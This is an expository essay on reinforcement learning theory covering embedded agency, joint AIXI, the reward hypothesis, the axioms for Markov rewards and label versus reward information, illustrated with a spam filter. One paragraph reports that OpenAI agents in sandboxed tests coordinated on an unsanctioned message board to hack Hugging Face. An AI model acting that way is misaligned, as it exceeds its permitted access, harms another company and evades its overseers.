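An agent sometimes does better if it never stops learning. In an experiment by Abel and colleagues, the rules of the environment switched among ten versions, with a probability of 0.001 at each step, and the agent couldn't see which version was in force. One agent always gave new experience the same weight, while another gradually reduced that weight to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more on average. This advantage depends on what the agents could remember. An agent with a large enough state to work out which version was in force could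 have followed one fixed policy, and we wouldn't need to call its changes of behaviour learning. Similarly, if spammers keep responding to what a filter blocks, a filter that uses only the current message has to keep changing its rule, while one with a long memory might apply a single rule about how spammers respond.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field's habit of treating learning as the search for a solution, after which the learner can stop. The habit follows from the Markov decision process, for which an optimal fixed policy provably exists. The paper calls for researchers to study learning as endless adaptation as well, but leaves open how to evaluate an agent when there is no solution to measure it against. Until someone answers that question, the old habit has a practical advantage for stable tasks, because a finished policy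 is much easier to test.

Their other main complaint is about the *environment spotlight*, the field's tendency to model environments in detail and neglect agents. (The third dogma is the reward hypothesis.) Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. Rewriting a learning task as a policy can easily repeat this imbalance, since it requires an exact reward but lets z stand for anything inside the learner. They think the field has trouble even posing some questions, such as where the agent ends and the environment begins.

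### The boundary between agent and environment

The usual set-up places the agent outside its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he doesn't have to think about himself. Their other example, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to influence. *Embedded* agents like Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

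A real spam filter is embedded too. It runs on a server that also handles attachments, so a malicious attachment could alter the filter's weights directly, without being an observation in the builders' model. Its provider may also run the same filter for a million customers. When one copy starts to block a phrase, so do all the others, and spammers react to a million filters changing at once. A model with one filter and one stream of mail would predict hardly any reaction.

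METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 also attributes the attack to its agents. The modelled environment was an isolated test, with about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes according to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), but the real environment included the other agents and another company's computers.

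Embedding also makes it harder for an agent to tell which action is best. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to scores and look for the presses that score highest. Emmy's choice is part of the world she is reasoning about, so she may be able to predict it. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10, and is already certain that she will take the $5. To calculate the expected value of taking the $10, she has to condition on an event with probability zero, which gives 0/0.

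Logical proof can go wrong as well. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and takes the $10 otherwise. Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". Given enough time to search, the program takes the $5, for the following reasons:

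1. If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5.
2. P would then be true. Its first half would be true because taking $5 does yield $5. Its second half would be true because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the program would not be taking the $10.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program's logic is strong enough to prove this fact. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that much about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
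4. So P does have a proof, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

The problem arises for an agent that must evaluate actions it won't take while also knowing a great deal about itself. An engineer outside the system could avoid it by running the program's world twice, once with each action. "The policy with the highest expected return" is well defined only if each alternative policy has a definite return, and an embedded agent can't assume that.

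### Ideal agents that model themselves

AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory, resembles Alexei. It considers every computable environment but is not computable itself, so none of those environments can contain it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct fix, *joint AIXI*, which uses a single distribution to predict both its observations and its own actions.

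As a result, joint AIXI treats its actions as evidence about the world, which Ortega and Braun's learner must not do. Suppose a filter considers two hypotheses equally likely. It expects to send the next message to spam with probability 0.9 if the first is true and 0.1 if the second is. If it updates like joint AIXI, sending the message to spam raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9 before any feedback arrives.

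Wyeth and Hutter show that this can cause trouble even in a trivial environment, where the reward is always a copy of the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the sequence of correct rewards shrinks towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's probability stays above a positive constant. However, no computer program could generate those action sequences, and joint AIXI might never choose one, so the theorem doesn't establish that the agent would behave badly. They also show that if the agent rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any computable deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem.

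Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves use the device. With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI can consider environments that contain agents like itself. But it still needs unlimited computing power, and they don't know how it would treat the possibility of improving itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work to study groups of learning agents. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, an assumption that fails when the environment contains other learners. The paper's agents therefore form beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which includes the agent and its learning process. If the true universe is among those an agent considers (a condition called a *grain of truth*),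 the agent's predictions converge to the correct ones, even while the other agents keep changing.

What an agent should do can change when it includes itself in its model. Suppose two exact copies of a program each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always does better by defecting, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. If it expects its copy to choose as it does, it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The first way of reasoning, causal decision theory, is the orthodox one. Meulemans and colleagues defend the second, a form of evidential decision theory, for embedded agents. Modelling each agent as a separate policy facing an independent environment assumes the first view, and therefore favours defection, without arguing for it.

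### Putting the agent inside a larger environment

One can reply that the boundary is only a modelling choice, because a large enough environment can include the agent's hardware. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for environments that can run any program and whose parts respond only to nearby parts. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a pattern of cells, some of which serve as its inputs, outputs and memory. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that, under a certain condition, this agent is equivalent to a policy with an internal state acting in a POMDP, so the representational claim can hold even for an embedded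 agent.

The theorem applies only if the agent's input cells are exactly the outside cells that determine how its memory changes over some number of steps. If the memory is a block of 10 × 10 cells, 44 surrounding cells can affect it in one step and 300 within five. If the designers count only the 12 cells along the top edge as inputs, a pattern that drifts in from the left can alter the memory without being an observation, and the theorem no longer applies.

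The builders of a real filter could try to meet the condition by counting everything that reaches the hardware as an observation, including an attachment that rewrites the filter's program. z would then have to include the program, and the fixed policy would become "run whatever program is in memory". That description is correct before and after an attack, but the builders can't use it to predict where the hospital's mail will go unless they also know which programs an incoming message could install.

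The larger environment also permanently limits the agent. In Lewandowski and colleagues' model, the environment has infinitely many states, while any agent inside it has a finite memory, however large. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world can't store a complete and accurate model of it, so guarantees for Bayesian learners no longer apply if they assume the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Extra memory can still help, as the one bit about orders did for the invoice filter, but in a world like this there may always be more histories that call for different actions but leave the agent in the same state.

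## Can every goal be written as a reward?

A filter with a perfect memory would still be optimised only for what its reward measures, so the objective claim depends on whether every goal has a suitable reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising expected cumulative reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates the hypothesis to 2004.

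In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising some reward. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains that if he was right, and the hypothesis holds in this form, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

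*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different proposal, that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. To maximise its food, for example, a squirrel has to spot nuts, remember where it buried them and keep them from rivals, so one simple reward might account for perception, memory and social skill. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) rejects this, arguing that reward maximisation doesn't explain many of these abilities, including language, perception and imitation.

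Either thesis could be true without the other. A single reward might be enough to produce an intelligent squirrel even if some human goals can't be written as a reward. A reward might also capture exactly what an owner wants done with her mail, yet a filter trained on it might never learn to understand a sentence. The theorems that follow are about the reward hypothesis.

### The easy yes

Suppose the goal is to behave exactly like a particular deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that the reward hypothesis is true in this case. The designer gives the agent +1 whenever it takes the action that policy would take, and −1 otherwise. The policy earns +1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn. With a discount rate of 0.9, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and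 a single wrong action on the first step would reduce that return by 2.

The designer must already know the right action in every state to write this reward. The reward also ranks imperfect policies badly. Suppose filters A and B each sort 1,000 messages. A makes one mistake, sending a hospital letter to spam. B makes two, both putting adverts in the inbox. Ignoring discounting, A earns 999 − 1 = 998 and B earns 998 − 2 = 996, although the owner would much rather have B.

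Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, consider this ranking essential. In a complex environment, a learning algorithm will rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to put the second-rate policies that it might find in the right order. (Many different rewards share the same best policy and disagree about the rest.)

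### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first decides what she wants, and then looks for a reward that would lead Bob to do it. What she wants can take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies, such as all filters that never lose a hospital letter.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
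- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, to get to a halfway point within twenty.

A reward expresses an ordering if the returns follow that order. It expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different expected returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

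Abel and colleagues consider only *Markov rewards*, which depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but nothing earlier. They assume finite numbers of states and actions, and they leave out the other use of rewards, guiding an agent while it is still learning. They prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions. Suppose a filter sorts messages into two folders, and the messages arrive alternately from Ann and Ben, whatever the filter does. The owner wants Ann and Ben to have separate folders but doesn't mind who gets which. Let 12 be the policy that puts Ann's messages in folder 1 and Ben's in folder 2, and name the others the same way. The owner accepts 12 and 21 but not 11 or 22.

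Let A₁ be the total discounted reward for putting all of Ann's messages in folder 1, and define A₂, B₁ and B₂ similarly. Since the filter's choices don't affect which messages arrive, the returns of the four policies are:

V(12) = A₁ + B₂  
V(21) = A₂ + B₁  
V(11) = A₁ + B₁  
V(22) = A₂ + B₂

The first two returns add up to A₁ + A₂ + B₁ + B₂, and so do the last two. But if both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first total would have to be larger than the second. So no Markov reward expresses this task, even in the looser sense. Abel and colleagues add that the task still can't be expressed even if Alice can also choose the discount rate, or how actions affect the next state.

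The looser version helps when, for example, the owner accepts anything except 22. By the same equation, if 11, 12 and 21 all had the same return, 22 would have it too, so the strict version is impossible. But a reward of 1 for each use of folder 1 and 0 for each use of folder 2 satisfies the looser version. Ignoring discounting, the return per pair of messages is 2 for 11, 1 for 12 and 21, and 0 for 22.

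In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the agent's position. If always going left, right, up or down are all optimal policies, then every direction is an optimal action on every square. An agent that wanders in circles therefore earns just as much reward as one that does the task.

Skalse and Abate's general rule is that a set of policies is the full set of best policies for some Markov reward if and only if we can describe it by listing the permitted actions for each state separately. Ann and Ben's folders don't meet this condition, because what the filter may do with Ben's mail depends on what it does with Ann's.

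In practice, the owner could simply pick policy 12 and reward only that. She could then no longer leave the choice to the filter, but this doesn't matter if both arrangements work equally well. If folder 2 turned out to be too small for Ben's attachments, though, the reward would push the filter towards the worse arrangement. In a related result, Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. Alice therefore needs to know where Bob will be working before she writes his reward.

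### A test for whether a reward exists

Although some tasks are inexpressible, there is an efficient way to find out which. For a fixed policy π, the expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards,

V^π = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. Once Alice has calculated ρ for two policies, "the first is better than the second" becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. *Linear programming* is a standard method that either finds numbers satisfying a list of such inequalities or shows that there are none.

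The list could be very long, since 20 states and 3 actions give 3²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 3.5 billion. But Abel and colleagues show that Alice only has to compare her acceptable policies with the unacceptable ones that differ from them in exactly one state. If she accepts a single policy, there are 20 × 2 = 40 of these neighbours.

The shortcut works because an agent can turn any policy into a best one through a series of improvements, each of which changes the action in one state. If every acceptable policy beats all the unacceptable neighbours, a series that starts from an acceptable policy never leaves the acceptable set. The best policy is therefore acceptable, so a series that starts from an unacceptable policy must enter the set. The last policy before it enters is one of the neighbours, which the acceptable policies beat, and every earlier policy in the series is worse still.

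The test takes polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and it produces a suitable reward when one exists. But it only works if rewards can be any real numbers. If they are limited to finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for NP-hard problems. The test also requires the exact probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another, which the builders of a real spam filter don't have.

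Abel and colleagues used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard environment had four states, three actions and random transition probabilities. They varied six features, including the number of states, the discount rate and the number of acceptable policies. For each setting, they tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. More sets were expressible under the looser version, and fewer were expressible when the acceptable policies differed a lot from one another.

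These experiments show that the two-state examples aren't isolated cases. But they are weak evidence of how often real goals fail the test, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may depend on the environments they picked.

A second experiment compared a reward from the test with the usual reward of +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a fire. The agent moved around a small grid and slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, agents with the reward from the test quickly learned an acceptable policy, while agents with the usual reward learned a policy slightly different from the two she accepted. The usual reward was easy to learn from, but it favored a less cautious policy than Alice wanted.

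### Putting history into the state

The owner can have separate folders for Ann and Ben if the state also records where the previous message went. She then gives the filter a reward of 1 when it switches folders and 0 when it doesn't. Since the messages alternate between senders, a filter that always switches keeps Ann and Ben apart, and it gets the same reward whichever folder it starts with. The reward is Markov because the previous folder is now part of the state. For the grid, the state could include the first direction the agent took.

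Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this kind of repair for goals that depend on the past, and Bowling and colleagues give a recipe that covers every case. Suppose the owner can assign a value u(h) to every history h, with u = 0 at the start, and wants the highest expected value. The reward for each step is then the change in u over that step, so the undiscounted return always equals the value of the whole history. For example, if u goes from 0 to 3, then to 2 and then to 7, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7.

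Including history in the state increases the number of states. A grid of 100 squares needs about 400 states if the agent has to remember its first direction. If a reward for the three-folder filter depends on where each of the last ten messages went, the number of states grows by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. With the full history, the number keeps growing with every message, so Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on it are a reasonable target for learning.

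Often a small addition to the reward is enough. Skalse and Abate mention *reward machines*, which add a simple automaton to track the few past events that matter. Ann and Ben's automaton would need to store only one bit.

The agent also needs access to that bit. Bowling and colleagues allow the goal to belong to a designer who observes more than the agent does. The owner might remember where Ann's message went and reward the filter accordingly, even if the filter has no memory. But the filter would then receive different rewards for what looked like the same action in the same state. Like the filter that couldn't see past orders, it might have no good way to choose.

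If the state can include the entire history, the claim about objectives requires almost as little as the claim about representation. It still requires the goal's owner to assign a value to every history and to judge risky prospects by their expected value, and some goals don't meet these requirements.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between *lotteries*, or probability distributions over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, it always produces a lottery that is at least as good. They also let the discount rate vary from step to step. On this interpretation, a goal can be written as a Markov reward if and only if it satisfies five axioms.

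*Completeness* requires that, given any two lotteries, the owner either prefers one or is indifferent between them. She violates it if she can't compare missing a friend's invitation with letting her child see an upsetting advert. This is different from indifference. If she were indifferent, she would prefer missing the invitation if it were slightly less important, but she may still be unable to compare the two.

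*Transitivity* requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Suppose three people share a mailbox and choose between filters A, B and C by majority vote. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority of two then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward can reproduce this cycle, because A's return would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

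The *independence* axiom requires that if the owner prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever the coin's bias. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints can break this axiom. Suppose the owner wants as little spam as possible, provided that the chance of losing a hospital letter is at most 1%. Filter A loses no letters but lets through ten pieces of spam a week. Filter B lets through no spam but has a 2% chance of losing a letter, so she prefers A.

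Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the mail server will do all the sorting perfectly this week, whichever filter she has installed. With A, she can expect five pieces of spam and no lost letters. With B, she can expect no spam and a 1% chance of losing a letter, which is just within her limit. She now prefers B, although both filters would perform exactly as before if the server didn't do the sorting.

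*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The owner who accepts no added risk of losing a hospital letter breaks this axiom. She prefers her current mail to a gamble between one less piece of spam and a lost letter, however small the risk of losing the letter, so no finite penalty could express her standard.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced these four axioms and proved that preferences satisfy all four if and only if those preferences rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. This result and the recipe above are enough to express such preferences as a reward that can depend on the whole history.

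A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom about time, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the same step t comes before either of two continuations, A and B. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The first step can therefore make the choice between A and B less important, but it can't reverse it. Ann and Ben's folders break this axiom. After the filter puts Ann's message in folder 1, folder 2 is better for Ben's, and after it puts Ann's message in folder 2, folder 1 is better for Ben's. When the axiom does hold, we can calculate the utility of a history one step at a time, as u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h), where r is the Markov reward.

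Abel and colleagues also describe a second kind of inexpressible task, in which Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't count this preference as a goal, since both policies produce the same histories. That is reasonable if the state is unreachable. But an owner may care what her filter would do with a kind of message that has never arrived. On this approach, she can express that concern only by treating such messages as possible.

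Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier studied variations on the fifth axiom. If the past never reverses a preference about the future, each step needs a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows, and the multiplier may be greater than 1. For example, if every filing error counts double once the owner has fallen ill, the step in which she falls ill has a multiplier of 2. The multiplier would be unnecessary if the state recorded her illness. Under a stronger axiom, the goal can be written as a plain sum of rewards. A still stronger axiom applies when only the final result matters, as in chess but not in figure skating. Each reward is then the change in a score assigned to each state.

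### Several objectives at once

Few owners write down their preferences between lotteries, so it can be hard to tell whether a practical goal satisfies the axioms. Skalse and Abate instead examine particular kinds of goal, assuming a fixed discount rate. They begin with goals that combine several rewards, such as one for blocking spam and another for protecting letters. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a goal's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too.

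Suppose two people share a filter, and its owner judges it by the lower of their two scores. Three filters score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), so she prefers the third. For a weighted sum with weights w₁ and w₂ to rank the third filter first, 4w₁ + 4w₂ must be greater than both 10w₁ and 10w₂. Adding these conditions gives 8(w₁ + w₂) > 10(w₁ + w₂), which is possible only if w₁ + w₂ is negative. But then (5, 5) would rank below (4, 4), although the owner prefers (5, 5), so no weighted sum can reproduce her ranking.

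The theorem also means that a single reward generally can't express strict priorities between objectives, a count of the targets a policy meets, or the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a limit. There are exceptions, such as when every policy meets the limit anyway. The theorem resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

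In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues challenge Silver and colleagues, arguing, partly from biological evidence, that learning with several rewards can capture important aspects of intelligence that learning with one can't. Skalse and Abate's theorem supports their position on which goals a designer can set, but it doesn't settle which abilities an agent could develop while pursuing a single reward.

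### Risk, possibility and randomness

An agent that maximises expected return prefers a 50% chance of earning 11, and otherwise nothing, to a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. A more cautious owner might judge each history by the square root of its return. That owner would prefer the certain 5, which scores about 2.24, to the gamble, which scores 0.5 × √11, or about 1.66, on average.

Taking the square root of each reward isn't the same as taking the square root of the total. If two steps earn 4 each, the square root of their total is about 2.83, but their individual square roots add up to 4. The first step should count for 2 and the second for about 0.83, so the right reward for a step depends on what the agent has already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount rate is at least 0.5,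 then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. So no Markov reward can turn a return into its square root, its logarithm or any other usual measure of cautious preference.

One remedy is to include the running total in the state. Another, which works for one type of caution, is to let the discount vary as Bowling and colleagues do. Suppose the owner values a history at 1 − 2^(−G), where G is its undiscounted return, so that each extra unit is worth half as much as the one before. If a step that earns 1 comes before a history that earns G, the value of the whole is

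1 − 2^(−(1 + G)) = ½ + ½ (1 − 2^(−G))

This has the form r(t) + γ(t) u(h), with a reward of ½ and a discount of ½ for that step. So this cautious goal has a Markov reward, and Skalse and Abate's theorem excludes it only because they keep the discount fixed.

Skalse and Abate also introduce *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which doesn't require the agent to go back. Similarly, a spam filter's owner might require that she can always recover a message. On a server that keeps spam for 30 days, the spam folder is harmless, but on one that deletes spam immediately, every use of it breaks her rule. For each server, an ordinary reward can rank policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward does so in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no difference.

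The builders could add "this message is recoverable" to the state, but then somebody has to work out when it is true. Skalse and Abate sketch a way for the agent to do this itself. While learning its main task, it would also learn how well it could return to the start if it tried, and its main reward would depend on that estimate. They leave building and testing such an agent to future work. If it worked, it could help with safety, because an agent that keeps its options open has some protection against errors in its reward or its training simulation.

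Markov rewards also can't require an agent to act at random. No reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy. The expected return of a random choice is the average of the returns for the three moves, so if the random choice is best, each move alone must be just as good. Adding history to the state doesn't help, because in any environment that responds only to what has happened so far, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one. Making the action a whole probability distribution, as in the log-score example, does help, because the reward can then depend on the probabilities.

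An agent may still be able to learn a goal that doesn't fit a single Markov reward. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, several kinds of caution and some modal tasks. An agent trained with one of these still has a policy in the representational sense, although its designers never reduced the goal to one reward.

### Are the axioms requirements of rationality?

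Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that anyone whose goals break the axioms is making a mistake. Bowling and colleagues write that no coherent goal involves cyclical preferences. The usual argument is that someone with such preferences would pay for a series of swaps that returns them to where they started. If an owner prefers filter A to B, B to C and C to A, she might start with A and pay $1 to swap it for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She would then have the filter she started with and $3 less.

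Psychologists have found that people often violate the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that what people do to pursue a goal is different from the goal itself, and that their theorem assumes people can express their goals rationally. This is a fair reply when someone agrees on reflection that she made a mistake, but some people keep preferences that violate the axioms even after thinking them over.

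In the *Allais paradox*, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of $1 million has been replaced with an 89% chance of nothing in both options. Under independence, a change common to both options shouldn't matter, so no utility function fits both choices, even one that depends on the whole history. Defenders of independence think these people are making an error, but critics think it is reasonable not to want to gamble with a guaranteed fortune.

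In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues direct most of their criticism at completeness. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice are comparable at all. She points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. A reward has to put everything on one scale, including a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Abel and colleagues admit that the reward hypothesis, their third dogma, is hardly a dogma. They want researchers to keep using rewards, to know what the five axioms exclude, and to consider other ways of describing goals.

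Groups cause a different difficulty. The three people who share a mailbox each have a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when they vote. A defender of the reward hypothesis can say that the household has three goals and no common one, so the cycle doesn't count against the hypothesis. But the household still needs a filter. A weighted sum of their utilities would provide a reward, but their rankings don't determine the weights, so someone would have to choose them. The reward hypothesis may be right about any one person with consistent preferences and still not determine what reward the builders of a shared system should use.

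The fifth axiom is easier to judge because it isn't a requirement of rationality. The owner can sensibly want Ann's and Ben's messages in separate folders without caring which folder each person's messages go in. If her goal breaks only this axiom, she has no reason to change it, but the state needs to be larger.

The other axioms matter most when a program infers the reward from people's judgements. Skalse and Abate note that most such methods fit a single Markov reward to the data, whether or not the preferences behind the data have that form. Suppose the program asks the owner whether it is worse to miss a friend's invitation or to show her child an upsetting advert, and allows only the answers "the first", "the second" and "equally bad". She can't compare them, so she chooses "equally bad". The fitted reward then gives both mistakes the same penalty, so the filter will let through one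 more upsetting advert whenever that saves two invitations, a trade she never agreed to.

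## Does the task become harder when it is rewritten?

Rewriting a task as reinforcement learning can make it harder to learn, even when the reward exactly matches the task's standard of success. How much harder depends mainly on what information the learner gets besides the reward, and on whether its actions affect what it observes next.

### What a label is worth

Suppose a filter has to sort messages into 1,000 folders instead of three, and at first every folder is equally likely. In information theory, learning that something with probability p is true provides log₂(1/p) bits of information. A correct label identifies one folder in 1,000, so it provides log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

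A right-or-wrong reward for a random guess carries far less. With probability 0.001 the guess is right, and the filter gets the full 10 bits. With probability 0.999 it is wrong, and the filter has ruled out only one folder, which is worth about 0.0014 bits. The average is

0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

so a label carries about as much information as 870 of these rewards.

The gap is much smaller with fewer folders. With three, a label carries 1.58 bits and a reward 0.92; with two, both carry 1 bit. The gap also narrows as the learner improves. Suppose the filter assigns probability 0.9 to one of the 1,000 folders and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 999. A label then carries about 1.47 bits on average, and a reward for guessing the favourite carries 0.47. Switching from full feedback to bandit feedback therefore loses the most information when there are many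 possible outputs and the learner is very uncertain which is right.

These figures are for an ideal learner, and practical algorithms may extract less. Many use gradient search, which makes small changes to the weights in whichever direction improves the results. Barto and Dietterich point out that a supervised learner can compute this direction from each example separately, whereas a reinforcement learner has to compare the rewards of two or more actions to find it.

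### Keeping the labels

The builders can avoid this loss by putting any labels they have into the observations. The next observation then carries the 10 bits, and the reward adds nothing that the filter couldn't compute without it. Full feedback becomes bandit feedback only if the rewriting drops the labels.

Hutter estimates how much the labels help his ideal agent. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes how answers depend on questions. If the agent sees worked examples, it only has to learn from the rewards that it should answer when asked, which takes a small, fixed amount of information regardless of K. If it sees only questions and rewards, it has to get all K bits from the rewards. For K = 10,000, it needs at least 10,000 right-or-wrong rewards, since each carries at most one bit, and many more if most of its early guesses are wrong. About 1,000 labels could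 carry the same information if each picked out one of 1,000 equally likely folders. The argument is informal and assumes an agent with unlimited computing power, but the comparison of information doesn't depend on the agent's design.

Without labels, a teacher may still be able to make the rewards more informative. A right-or-wrong reward provides a full bit of information only when both outcomes are equally likely. For an agent learning a complicated game, Hutter suggests rating each move and adjusting the standard to the agent's experience, so that about half of its moves count as good. This changing standard is used only for teaching, and the agent is still ultimately judged by whether it wins.

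### What a general agent has to find out

Even with full feedback, a general-purpose agent may lack knowledge its builders have. An agent rewarded for predicting bits receives the same information as an ordinary predictor, but Hutter's bound on its errors is exponential in K, while the bound for his universal predictor is only proportional to K. Here K is now the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence.

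The predictor assumes that its guesses don't affect the sequence. The agent's prior covers every computable environment, including ones that respond to its guesses. For a fixed sequence, guessing 0 and being wrong gives the same information as guessing 1 and being right, since both mean that the bit was 1, but they aren't equivalent under the agent's prior. Hutter identifies this asymmetry as the reason the agent is harder to analyse.

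He suspects that the agent does much better than its bound, because the agent and the predictor choose their guesses with very similar formulas, and because he couldn't construct a sequence on which the agent makes more errors than some fixed multiple of K. He also writes that the agent would be inadequate for realistic applications if the exponential bound were tight. The large gap between what he could prove about the two systems may therefore be much larger than the gap in their performance. Builders who know that the filter's choices don't affect later mail can avoid the issue by designing the learner around that fact.

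### Why an agent may have to explore

If an agent's actions determine what it learns, always choosing the action that looks best can be a mistake. Hutter shows this with the problem of finding the lowest value of an unknown function. Suppose there are two buttons, each with a fixed value of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The agent presses the first button and finds that its value is 2. The expected value of the second is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. An agent that minimises only the expected value of its next press will press the first button forever, although there is a 25% chance that the second has a value of 1.

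Whether to try the second button depends on how many presses are left. With n presses left, staying with the first button costs 2n. Trying the second costs 2.5 on average. The agent can then use whichever button costs less, at an average of (1 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.75 per press, so the expected total is 2.5 + 1.75(n − 1). Both plans cost 6 when three presses are left, but with ten left, trying the second button costs 18.25 and staying with the first costs 20.

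The result also depends on which presses count toward the score. If only the last one counts, trying the second button is worthwhile even with just two presses left, because the trial can't lower the score. Whoever rewrites a task therefore affects how much the agent should explore when they decide whether its early mistakes count.

Barto and Dietterich trace the need for exploration to the kind of thing the agent is looking for. Anyone searching a telephone directory for "Adam Smith" can recognise the name on sight and stop. Being the better of two options is a relative property, so the agent has to examine the worse option too. (If the first button had cost 1, the agent could have stopped, but only because it knew that nothing could cost less.)

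A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm might explore even when the mail filter is given the correct folder after every choice. It would then misfile some of the owner's mail to get information that the labels already provide.

### Turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning

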